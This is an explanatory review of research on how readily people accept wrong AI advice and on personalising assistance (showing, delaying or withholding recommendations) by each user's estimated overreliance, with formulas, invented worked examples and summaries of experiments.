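# Personalising AI Assistance to How Much Each User Over-Accepts AI Advice

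## What overreliance is and how AI assistance can be varied

Many AI systems recommend an answer, often with an explanation, and leave the decision to a person. People sometimes accept recommendations that are wrong, and some do so far more often than others. In personalised AI assistance, the system estimates how readily a particular user accepts wrong advice and adjusts what it shows them, from a full recommendation to nothing.

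Suppose two border officers compare the same photographs of two different people, and their software wrongly recommends "match". The first officer accepts the recommendation and lets the traveller through. The second compares the ears and the jaw, concludes that the software is wrong and stops the traveller. Accepting wrong advice, as the first officer did, is overreliance, while rejecting correct advice is underreliance, an error that the software could have prevented.

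A person relies on AI appropriately when they accept right advice and reject wrong advice. In their review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that this requires being able to tell right advice from wrong, since someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will also score well. These terms all describe behaviour, which is why Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) separate overreliance from trust in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A user in a hurry, for example, may follow a system without trusting it much.

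Joint accuracy, the accuracy of the final decisions a person makes with AI assistance, is what ultimately matters. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, where assistance makes the person more accurate, from impairment, where it makes the person less accurate. Complementarity is a stricter standard that requires joint accuracy to exceed both the person's accuracy alone and the AI's accuracy alone. Most teams do not achieve it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

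### Measuring overreliance

The basic measure is a fraction:

overreliance rate = wrong recommendations the person accepted ÷ wrong recommendations the person saw

The overreliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that a user accepts. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two users each accept 80 of them. One accepts exactly the 80 right ones and has an overreliance rate of zero. The other accepts 64 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so the rate is 80%. A high acceptance rate alone is therefore weak evidence of overreliance, because it may only mean that the AI is usually right.

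Researchers also use measures that require the person to give a first answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. The switch fraction is how often the person changes to the AI's answer when their first answer differs from it. Weight of advice, which suits numerical answers, is the distance the person moved from their first answer divided by the distance from that answer to the advice, |final − first| ÷ |advice − first|. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully.

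In this invented example, one person counts the coins in six photographs, sees the AI's count and answers again.

| Photograph | Right answer | First answer | AI recommendation | Final answer | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 4 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 | – |
| 5 | 80 | 100 | 60 | 90 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | – |

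The AI is wrong on photographs 3, 4 and 5, and the person ends up with its number on 3 and 4, so the overreliance rate is 2/3. The person's first answer differs from the AI's on photographs 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the person switches on 1 and 3, so the switch fraction is 1/2. Weight of advice averages 0.56 over the same four photographs. The switch fraction and weight of advice don't use the right answers, so the helpful switch on photograph 1 and the harmful one on photograph 3 count the same. On photograph 5, the person moves a little towards the AI's wrong answer and ends up closer to the right one.

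The person was right on two photographs before seeing the advice and two afterwards, having changed from wrong to right on photograph 1 and from right to wrong on photograph 3. The AI was right on three. Accuracy relative to AI is the person's accuracy minus the accuracy of the recommendations in the same session, which here is 33% − 50%, or about −17 percentage points.

In photograph 4, the person made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer, but the formula still counts this as acceptance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases on the ground that nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also counts only cases of initial disagreement, which would lower this person's overreliance from 2/3 to 1/2. The overreliance formula that Raees and Papangelis print gives 1/4 for the same answers, because it divides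 the number of right first answers that the person abandoned for wrong ones by the number of all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right.

Overreliance rates are hard to compare across studies when they have different denominators. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help, and overreliance was only 1.7% of the occasions on which the team had started out right. That figure is not comparable to a rate of 40% or 50% calculated as a share of wrong recommendations.

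Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, argue that coincidences like photograph 4 matter little in their logic puzzles, because each puzzle has many possible answers and because coincidence should raise everyone's overreliance rate by about the same amount. The second reason is weaker, since people who are worse at a task will arrive at the AI's wrong answer on their own more often.

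When a task has only two possible answers, coincidence can account for most of the overreliance rate. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave lay participants the border officers' task with a real face-recognition model. On the pairs that the model got wrong, participants who had not yet seen its answer made the same mistake 26% of the time. Participants who saw its answer from the start made that mistake in about 28% of their final decisions, based on the shares of decisions that the paper reports. Nearly all of that apparent overreliance could come from people and the model making the same errors on difficult faces.

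Computing the rate also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters know this because they choose the questions, but in ordinary use it is usually unknown. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that much of what people ask chatbots, such as career advice, has no agreed right answer. The rate is also harder to measure when the AI is accurate, because it gives few wrong recommendations. The face-recognition model was right 92.5% of the time, so a block of 40 pairs held just three wrong recommendations, and a person's rate over one block could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This is one reason to use probe questions, which come with deliberately wrong AI advice.

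### What a system can show

In the usual design, called AI-before, the recommendation and its explanation appear with the question. With AI-after, the person answers first, then sees the same material and may change the answer. A system can also show an explanation or supporting information without a recommendation, offer advice on demand, or give no assistance on that question (No-AI).

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) compared three of these designs on puzzles in which participants prescribe medicines to sick aliens. The AI scored 0.70 on a scale that gives half credit for a medicine that works but is not the best one. Accepting such a medicine from the AI also counted as overreliance. In the periods without a timer in the first experiment, which had 159 participants, No-AI participants averaged a score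 of 0.58 and took 63 seconds per puzzle. With AI-before, the average score was 0.74, the time 48 seconds and the overreliance rate 0.51. With AI-after, the figures were 0.75, 65 seconds and 0.37.

So AI-after was associated with less overreliance and almost identical accuracy, but took 17 seconds longer per puzzle. The difference in overreliance is less certain than this suggests, because in a second experiment with 316 participants, AI-before produced significantly more overreliance than AI-after only among people working under time pressure. Accuracy was again similar.

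AI-after reduces overreliance without improving accuracy, probably because people also reject correct advice once they have committed to an answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis consistent with this explanation. It covers 206 decisions by 27 people, all cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The odds of adopting the AI's answer fell by about 42% with each additional point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right.

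Kokje and colleagues also conclude from three experiments that delaying advice can reduce overreliance, but that people then reject more correct advice, and overall accuracy does not differ significantly from AI-before. In the experiment closest to AI-after, 86 participants answered first and saw the AI's judgement only if it contradicted theirs. They accepted the contradicting advice 16% of the time when it was wrong, and kept their own wrong answer 41% of the time when the contradicting advice was right.

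The results of the same experiment look different as shares of all decisions. Rejections of correct advice fell from 5.58% with AI-before to 4.01% with the delay, because participants had usually found the right answer already and had no advice to reject. Decisions that ended on the AI's wrong answer rose from 2.12% to 2.82%. That 2.82% includes only 0.9% of decisions in which participants gave in to the AI. In the other 1.92%, they had made the AI's mistake on their own, and because the AI agreed with them, nothing on the screen prompted them to check again. The 2026 finding therefore applies to how people treat advice that contradicts them, not to how many errors they end up making.

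On-demand advice does no better on average. In another of the face-matching experiments, 80 participants could press a key to see the AI's judgement and did so on 26.5% of the pairs. They followed advice they had asked for more readily than advice shown from the start. The researchers think people ask when they are unsure, which is also when they have trouble noticing a mistake. On pairs where the AI was right, participants did slightly worse than with AI-before, because they often went without advice that would have helped.

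There is little evidence on explanation-only assistance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compared three displays for time-critical medical decisions: no AI support, an AI summary of the relevant information, and that summary followed by a recommendation. Participants ranked both AI displays as more effective than no support, but these rankings do not measure accuracy. Under time pressure, people can also miss advice that arrives late. Participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared in 103 of the 306 decisions where it would have been correct, and in 31 of the 102 where it would have been incorrect.

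Far more studies add an explanation to a recommendation, which usually makes people accept more recommendations without getting better at detecting errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning significantly raised overreliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect. The style of the explanation may also matter. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants beat the AI's accuracy about as often with a neutral explanation as with the prediction alone, but less often when the explanation was written to persuade.

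Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices and found that explanations improved accuracy, but not by helping people spot bad advice. The AI was right 75% of the time, so people could become more accurate just by accepting more of its advice, whether right or wrong.

No-AI removes overreliance but also withholds the AI's right answers. On the alien puzzles, participants scored 0.58 without advice and about 0.75 with it. In face matching, too, participants did significantly worse without advice than with either form of it. Using No-AI for every decision is hard to defend when the AI is better than the person. It makes more sense for selected decisions, if the system can identify them.

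A system can also use the AI's answer without showing it to the person who decides. Berger (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. It was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, which Berger attributes to people being unable to tell correct advice from incorrect advice well enough. The procedure requires a second person's time whenever the first person and the AI disagree.

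### Adapting to the user and adapting to the case

None of these designs is best on every count, and average results can hide differences in what users need. A personalised system first estimates how strongly the user tends to overrely, which is feasible because the tendency is fairly steady within a session. It then applies an assistance policy, a rule that picks the type of assistance based on what the system knows about the user and the decision at hand. For a user who accepts almost all AI advice, the policy might choose AI-after or No-AI. A user who checks each recommendation might get AI-before throughout and save time.

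A system can also vary its assistance without knowing anything about the user. Noti and Chen, whose work Swaroop and colleagues describe, trained a classifier to show recommendations about reoffending only where the AI was more likely than the human decision-maker to be right, and joint accuracy rose. This approach adapts assistance to the case, using properties of the decision such as the AI's uncertainty, and treats all users the same. When a system adapts to the user, two people facing the same decision may see different assistance. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a tool that learns a separate policy for each decision-maker.

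Many policies mix the two. Swaroop and colleagues' 2025 policy hides the recommendation from overreliers, the half of participants with the higher overreliance rates, when the AI is uncertain. It shows uncertain recommendations to everyone else, because those users can check a wrong answer and learn from it. If such a policy beats giving everyone AI-before, part of the gain may come from hiding doubtful recommendations, which requires no knowledge of the user. Measuring that part would require a comparison group in which the system hides uncertain recommendations from everybody.

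## When personalisation can raise joint accuracy: the theory

Some arithmetic shows how much such a comparison group could matter. Personalisation can raise joint accuracy only if the best type of assistance differs between users. It isn't enough for users to differ in how much they overrely. If hiding doubtful advice makes one user 20 points more accurate and another 2 points more accurate, the system should hide it from both, and it gains nothing by finding out which user is which. In general:

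gain from knowing the user = average accuracy when each user gets the type of assistance that suits them best − average accuracy when everyone gets the single type that is best on average

If a system knows its users perfectly, the gain in joint accuracy from personalisation is never negative, and it is zero whenever one type of assistance is best for everyone. Swaroop and colleagues suggested in 2023 that overreliers and not-overreliers might use the types of assistance differently. Personalisation produces a gain only if that difference is large enough to change which type is best.

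### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A system flags the cases on which the AI is uncertain, and the AI is right on only 30% of them. In these cases, users accept 95% of its correct advice. They are right 60% of the time when they see no advice or have rejected wrong advice. Each question has several possible answers, so a user who rejects one wrong answer may still choose another. A user who rejects the right answer always ends up wrong.

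With advice on the screen, a user can get a flagged case right in two ways. The AI may be right and the user accepts, which happens in 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 of cases. Or the AI may be wrong, and the user rejects its answer and finds the right one, which happens in 0.70 × (1 − o) × 0.60 of cases, where o is the user's overreliance rate. So:

accuracy with advice = 0.285 + 0.42(1 − o)

accuracy without advice = 0.60

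Accuracy is the same with and without advice at o = 0.25. A user with an overreliance rate of 0.8 is right 36.9% of the time with advice, so withholding it raises their accuracy by about 23 points. A user with a rate of 0.2 is right 62.1% of the time with advice, so showing it raises their accuracy by about 2 points. The best assistance differs between these two users, but the first gains much more from receiving it.

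If half of all users have a rate of 0.8 and half have a rate of 0.2, showing flagged advice to everyone gives an average accuracy of 49.5% and personalising gives 61.1%, a gain of 11.6 points. But withholding flagged advice from everyone gives 60%, about 91% of that gain. Researchers who compared personalised assistance only with constant advice would attribute all 11.6 points to personalisation. Knowing the user adds only 1.1 points over withholding from everyone, or 0.2 points over all decisions if the system flags a fifth of cases. Swaroop and colleagues tested a similar policy in a 2025 experiment, and its results can be compared with these numbers.

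The less accurate the AI is on flagged cases, the less the best policy depends on the user. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments with film-trivia questions that the AI answered wrongly almost every time. Participants working alone were right 27.5% of the time, and those with access to the AI were right 9.2% of the time. Hiding the advice on questions like these is the best policy for almost everyone, but a working system would have to predict which questions they are.

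### When knowing the user is worth more

The conclusion that one rule for everybody captures most of the gain depends on the 30% figure. The table varies that figure and keeps the rest of the example fixed, including the even split between the two kinds of user.

| AI accuracy on flagged cases | Overreliance rate above which withholding is better | Show to everyone | Withhold from everyone | Personalise | Gain from knowing the user |
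|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.15 | 43.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 49.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 1.1 points |
| 40% | 0.39 | 56.0% | 60.0% | 63.4% | 3.4 points |
| 50% | 0.58 | 62.5% | 60.0% | 65.8% | 3.3 points |
| 60% | 0.88 | 69.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 0 |

When the AI is right 20% of the time, both kinds of user do better without the advice, and when it is right 60% of the time, both do better with it. Knowing which kind of user is being advised helps only in between. The gain peaks at just under 5 points when the AI is right about 46% of the time, where showing and withholding the advice work equally well on average. At 50%, withholding the advice from everyone is worse than showing it to everyone, so applying the lesson of the first example here would lower accuracy.

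The user's own skill matters as well as their overreliance rate. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 30% of flagged cases. A user with an overreliance rate of 0.8 who is right only 30% of the time when deciding alone would score 32.7% with that AI's advice and 30% without it. This user should see the advice despite their heavy overreliance, because their own accuracy is so low. A policy based only on overreliance would withhold it. Such users may be common, since people who are worse at a task also tend to have higher overreliance rates.

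The example also assumes that not-overreliers accept as much correct advice as everyone else, but people who reject a lot of wrong advice may well reject more correct advice too. If the users with a rate of 0.2 accepted only 80% of correct advice instead of 95%, they would score 57.6% with advice and would do better deciding alone. Showing them advice is worthwhile only if they accept more than 88% of the correct advice. The 95% may be optimistic, given how often Kokje and colleagues' participants kept a wrong answer despite correct advice.

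A system that estimates overreliance will put some users in the wrong group, and one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. At 30% AI accuracy, showing flagged advice to an overrelier lowers joint accuracy on those cases by 23 points, while hiding it from a not-overrelier lowers it by 2. If the system misplaces the same share of each group, personalising becomes worse than withholding from everyone once that share passes one in twelve. This means the system should be about 92% sure that a user is a not-overrelier before it shows them a flagged recommendation. At 40% AI accuracy, personalising remains the better choice until the system misplaces about 31% of users.

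### Accepting the right amount and accepting the right advice

The overreliance rate does not measure how well a person chooses which advice to accept. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates the quantity of reliance (the share of recommendations a person accepts) from its quality (how well the person tells right recommendations from wrong ones). In the paper's example, an AI is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no questions and a person accepts 7 of its recommendations. The person scores 100% if those are the 7 right ones, but 40% if all three rejections fall on right recommendations. Someone who accepts 7 at random can expect 58%.

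For a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong, Schoeffer and colleagues give the expected accuracy as

A × a + (1 − A) × (1 − a)

where A is the share of advice accepted and a is the AI's accuracy. As long as the AI is right more than half the time, this rises with every extra recommendation the person accepts. Such a person does best by accepting everything. A warning that cut their acceptance from 100% to 70% would reduce their overreliance rate, and would also take their accuracy from 70% to 58%. So a policy that makes overreliers more sceptical of all advice can easily backfire. It has to help them be sceptical in the right places.

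The more accurate the AI, the fewer of its recommendations a person can reject and still beat it. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the person must accept more than 40% of its recommendations, and if it is right 90% of the time, more than 80%. A person can also beat the AI by luck. In the ten-question example, someone who accepts 7 recommendations at random beats it 18% of the time, so a system that judged its users on ten decisions would often mistake luck for skill.

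These results hold for questions with two answers and an AI that is better than chance, so they do not cover the flagged cases in the worked example. If an AI were known to be right on only 30% of yes-or-no questions, a system could reverse the AI's answers.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, and measure how much accuracy people lose through each kind of mistake. They measure reliance by the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and picks whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right. In their framework, a person overrelies if they go with the AI more often than this ideal decision-maker does. *Reliance loss* is the accuracy a person loses by following the AI too often or too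 rarely, even if they choose the occasions as well as possible. *Discrimination loss* is the accuracy they lose by following it on the wrong occasions.

In another invented example, suppose a user and an AI disagree on ten questions. The AI is right on six and the user on four, and the information on the screen is enough to tell who is right on each. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI six times and scores 10. Anna also follows it six times, but twice when it is wrong, and scores 6. Ben follows it eight times, including all six times it is right, and scores 8. Ben overrelies by Guo and colleagues' definition and Anna doesn't, even though Ben scores higher. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the ideal decision-maker's improvement over always using the better source, which here is 10 − 6 = 4. Anna's discrimination loss is therefore 4/4 and Ben's reliance loss is 2/4. Both accept two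 of the AI's four wrong answers, so both have an overreliance rate of 50% on these questions, and a system that sorted users by that rate would treat them alike.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this did little harm. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which is Anna's problem. The main calculation probably exaggerates how well anyone could have done, because nearly every question was unique and the ideal decision-maker in effect knew the answers, but the conclusion held with a more conservative benchmark. In a second dataset, on predictions of re-arrest, people who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. That fits the finding that AI-after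 reduces overreliance without improving accuracy.

Turning a user's general trust up or down can only address reliance loss. Hiding advice where the AI is probably wrong does some of the discriminating for the user, which is more valuable when discrimination is the larger loss. There is some evidence that this works. According to *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), selective policies by Noti and Chen and by Ma and colleagues achieved complementarity. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that in fact-checking, once the AI handles some cases alone and people handle the rest, showing people the AI's predictions adds a negligible benefit.

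### Overlapping information and misjudged trust

Agarwal and co-authors identified two mistakes behind the disappointing results of AI assistance for radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they ignored how much the two overlapped. Agarwal and co-authors concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

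*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by a group led from MIT, builds a theory around the same two mistakes. In it, the benefit of advice equals the value of the new information it contains minus a penalty for using it badly. Someone who combined information perfectly would never do worse for seeing advice, since they could give it zero weight. Hiding advice can therefore improve accuracy only because people misuse it.

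*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds differences in trust. The first bias in its model is *correlation neglect*. If a doctor and an AI both base a diagnosis on the same shadow in an X-ray, their agreement is weak confirmation, but a doctor who overlooks the overlap counts the shadow twice. The second is giving the AI's evidence too much or too little weight.

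In the model, evidence is a number (the log-odds) whose sign favours one of two answers and whose size shows how strongly. A person who completely ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

own evidence + β × AI's evidence

where β is trust, and β = 1 means taking the AI's evidence at face value. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Advice can make this person less accurate only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2. For a wary person with β = 0.5, that means an overlap above 0.75. At β = 1 it means an overlap above 0.5, and for an overtrusting person with β = 1.5, above 0.25. The AI also has to be weak. At an overlap of 0.9, the advice harms these three people only if the AI's capability, a measure of how informative its evidence is, falls below 60%, 80% and 87% of their own.

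So with an overlap of 0.9 and an AI that is 70% as capable as the user, the wary user should see the advice and the other two shouldn't. Personalisation can only help when users differ in this way, but here the effects are small. For users who are right 76% of the time alone, the paper's accuracy formula implies that seeing the advice raises the wary user's accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points and lowers the others' by about 0.3 and 0.7. The losses are much smaller than in the worked example because Kong and colleagues assume that the AI conveys how strong its evidence is in each case. Users can then give weak advice little weight, which they can't do if they see only "match" or "no match".

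Distrusting the AI (β below 1) may help a person who double-counts evidence, because it dampens the double-counting. But distrust also wastes a strong AI's advice, so the best level of trust depends on the AI and the task. Infobae describes interfaces that would act on this by warning users when the AI's reasoning overlaps with their own and encouraging them to use its advice more when it doesn't.

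Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers and found that accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI. The workers trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence roughly a quarter of the weight it deserved (β = 0.285). With GPT-4o they reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone.

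The paper's headline accuracy gain of 2.6 points comes from a simulation that didn't change any worker's trust. Where a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the simulation replaced the worker's final choice with whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. This rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly worse than always accepting GPT-4o's answer. With Llama, the same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because workers could read the AI's reasoning, which the rule didn't take into account.

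Very little of this gain comes from knowing the user. Kong and colleagues estimated one level of trust for the whole group, and the rule uses no lasting trait of any worker, only their confidence on the current question. The rule also relies on the AI's accuracy on each question, which the researchers measured by collecting up to 50 of the AI's answers and checking them against the right one. A system facing new questions cannot do this.

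The experiment also provides little evidence about harm from double-counting. The main estimates of overlap were 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and at the workers' level of trust, advice would do harm only above an overlap of about 0.86. A second method gave estimates of 0.48 and 0.37, also well below that threshold. The data rule out the possibility that workers ignore overlap completely, but the two methods give very different estimates of how far workers allow for it.

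### Users who react to the policy

These models describe people whose habits stay the same when the assistance changes. Kong and colleagues assume that people know how capable they and the AI are, and that they trust every piece of advice equally. Guo and colleagues assume that people form their own answer before consulting the AI's. That assumption fails for people who accept recommendations without thinking about the question, who are also the most obvious candidates for personalised assistance.

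Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time overall but only 30% of the time on the fifth of cases that the system flags. If the system hides the AI's advice on those cases, the remaining recommendations are right 92.5% of the time. Real users may notice what the system hides and learn to accept the remaining recommendations more readily, which helps in most cases but makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

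Seeing advice can also change how hard people think. The worked example assumes users have the same 60% chance of finding the right answer whether they never saw advice or rejected it. If seeing advice made them try less hard, and they found the right answer only 50% of the time after rejecting wrong advice, the threshold would fall from an overreliance rate of 0.25 to 0.10. Users with a rate of 0.2 would then also do better without flagged advice, so there would be no reason to tell the two groups apart.

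## Estimating a person's overreliance from behaviour and questionnaires

A system can personalise its assistance only if how a user has responded to wrong advice predicts how they will respond to it later. Swaroop and colleagues tested this in the time-pressure study with the sick aliens and found that people stay fairly consistent over a 20-minute session.

### Consistency within a session

Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of treatment rules. One rule prescribed tranquillisers for an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Low blood pressure wasn't on the list of symptoms, so the participant had to derive it from the rule that brain fog causes low blood pressure. The AI recommended a medicine and gave one of these derived symptoms as its explanation. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a weaker but effective one 20% of the time, and a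 wrong one 20% of the time. Participants got no feedback on their answers.

Accepting the weaker medicine counts as overreliance, so the rate also includes people who check that the AI's medicine works but don't look for a better one.

Participants got AI-before, AI-after, No-AI or a random mix of the three. In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with on-screen timers in alternate blocks. One timer counted down the block, and the other gave each puzzle a recommended 60 seconds and turned red when that time ran out. In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes without a break, with timers throughout or none at all.

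Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by overreliance rate and tested whether a person's group early in the session predicted their group later. The last column below shows the share of people who were in the same group both times, roughly converted from their statistics. The conversion assumes two equal groups, so chance would give 50%.

| Comparison | People | χ² | p | Same group both times |
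|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first half and second half | 93 | 16.28 | < 0.0001 | 71% |
| Experiment 2 without timers, first half and second half | 130 | 19.6 | < 0.0001 | 69% |
| Experiment 2 with timers, first half and second half | 136 | 16.1 | < 0.0001 | 67% |
| Experiment 1, first block (with timers) and the other three | 59 | 7.47 | 0.0063 | 68% |
| Experiment 1, first block (without timers) and the other three | 41 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 54% |

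About three in ten people changed groups between the two ten-minute halves. Much of that could be noise, because each half contained few bad recommendations. In the second experiment, AI-before participants took 41 seconds per puzzle with timers and 76 without, so they completed about 8 to 15 puzzles in each half and saw only three to six bad recommendations.

Suppose each person belongs to one of two fixed groups, and the two halves of the session misclassify people independently. A 70% match between the halves would then mean that ten minutes of observation classifies about 82% of people correctly. In the previous section's worked example, that is accurate enough for personalisation to help when the AI is right on 40% of flagged cases, but not when it is right on 30%.

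The prediction failed only when the first block had no timers. Swaroop and colleagues think that people learned to work fast once they encountered timers and kept doing so afterwards, so their earlier behaviour poorly predicted their later behaviour. That is plausible, but the test was also weak, with only 41 people and five minutes of puzzles.

People's overreliance rates change with the circumstances, even when their rank relative to one another stays the same. In the second experiment, timers raised average overreliance with AI-before from 0.41 to 0.59. Without timers, people who got AI-before as part of the random mix overrelied on it more than people who got it every time (p = 0.001), which the researchers call a scarcity effect. A system that starts withholding advice may therefore change the rate it has just measured.

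Swaroop and colleagues also compared each group's accuracy with that of the AI alone and No-AI participants. Not-overreliers were more accurate than both, a result called complementarity, with every type of assistance, with and without timers. Overreliers did not achieve this in any condition. The pattern held when the researchers grouped people using the first half of the session and measured their accuracy in the second, except that without timers, not-overreliers with AI-before were only marginally more accurate than No-AI participants (p = 0.06).

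This is weaker evidence for personalisation than it seems. Accepting bad advice lowers accuracy, so grouping and scoring people on the same answers favours not-overreliers almost by definition. The second-half analysis fixes that problem, but the comparison with No-AI is still biased because No-AI participants saw no advice, so nobody could sort them by overreliance. The not-overreliers may simply be more careful, and might have outscored the unsorted No-AI group even without AI.

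In an exploratory analysis of people who got the random mix under time pressure, overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles with AI-before and 70% with AI-after. Not-overreliers scored about the same with either and were faster with AI-before. A system could therefore have gained the extra accuracy by using AI-after on hard puzzles for everyone. Knowing who overrelied would only have saved the not-overreliers some time, by letting the system give them AI-before.

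### Other days, other tasks and the effect of study design

Twenty minutes on one kind of puzzle cannot show that overreliance is a lasting trait. A person who accepts all the advice may be tired that day, and checking the medicine for every alien in the puzzle doesn't mean someone would also check a translation. Swaroop and colleagues (2025) expect the tendency to depend on the task and perhaps on the day, and they recommend estimating it afresh for each new task. A direct test would measure the same people on several tasks, or at two different times. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) measured advice taking twice, two weeks apart, in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*.

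In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) followed overreliance across separate sessions to test their suspicion that experiments create it by making people do long runs of tedious tasks. Their 47 participants guessed people's occupations from 50 short biographies, with AI suggestions that were wrong once in every five. Some participants did all 50 in one session, and the others did ten sets of five, at least an hour apart.

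In the single session, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per set of five, or 13 points from the first set to the last. People also spent less and less time on each biography. Spreading the work over many sessions didn't clearly help. Among people who did so, overreliance fell slightly over time for those who saw no explanations but rose for those who did, and individual rates did not differ significantly between one session and many. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the short ones may have been tedious too. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether people had grown bored or come to trust the AI more.

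These studies report how the average rate of over-acceptance changed, but not whether the same individuals stayed high from one session to the next. A personalised system would need that information. If everyone's rate rises together, a system can still rank its users correctly, but a cut-off set in the first few minutes will soon class too many people as overreliers.

Long runs of tasks don't always produce overreliance. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) had 132 people identify objects in 256 distorted images, 192 of them with AI help. People who worked with a classifier less accurate than themselves still outperformed it, so they cannot have accepted all its answers. The researchers give three possible reasons: people are very good at recognising everyday objects, they had to rate their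 confidence each time, and they saw the right answer after every image.

Participants in the alien puzzles got no feedback and had no experience of treating aliens. These conditions probably cause some of the overreliance in such experiments, so a person's rate there may be a poor predictor of their rate in a job they know well. Some people in the image study may still have overrelied, because average accuracy can be good even when a few people accept nearly all the advice.

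### What questionnaires predict

Questionnaires are attractive because a system could use one to classify a user before the user's first decision. The most studied trait is Need for Cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. One item in a version printed in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) is "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much", and agreeing with it lowers the score.

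Interest in Need for Cognition goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which tested designs that make people think before they accept advice, including AI-after. The designs reduced overreliance, and people high in Need for Cognition benefited more. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) states what has become the common view, that people high in this trait overrely less. Three later tests by Swaroop and colleagues support this view only weakly. The table shows how the traits of overreliers and not-overreliers differed.

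| Trait | Time-pressure study, no timers (138 people) | Time-pressure study, timers (138 people) | 2025 study, experiment 1 (147 people) | 2025 study, experiment 2 (526 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for Cognition | lower, p = 0.10 | no clear link | lower, p = 0.038 | lower, p = 0.13 |
| Openness | no clear link | no clear link | lower, p = 0.020 | no clear link |
| Neuroticism | lower, p = 0.07 | lower, p = 0.16 | no clear link | lower, p < 0.001 |
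| Agreeableness | no clear link | no clear link | no clear link | higher, p = 0.022 |
| Actively Open-minded Thinking | not measured | not measured | not measured | lower, p < 0.001 |

Openness, Neuroticism and Agreeableness belong to the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, and Actively Open-minded Thinking is the willingness to consider opinions other than one's own. The 2025 paper is inconsistent about Neuroticism. Overreliers score higher according to a heading, but lower according to the text and the negative coefficient below it. Lower scores would also fit the time-pressure study. The correlations in both papers don't match their p values, perhaps because they are regression coefficients, so they can't be used to judge how strong the relationships are.

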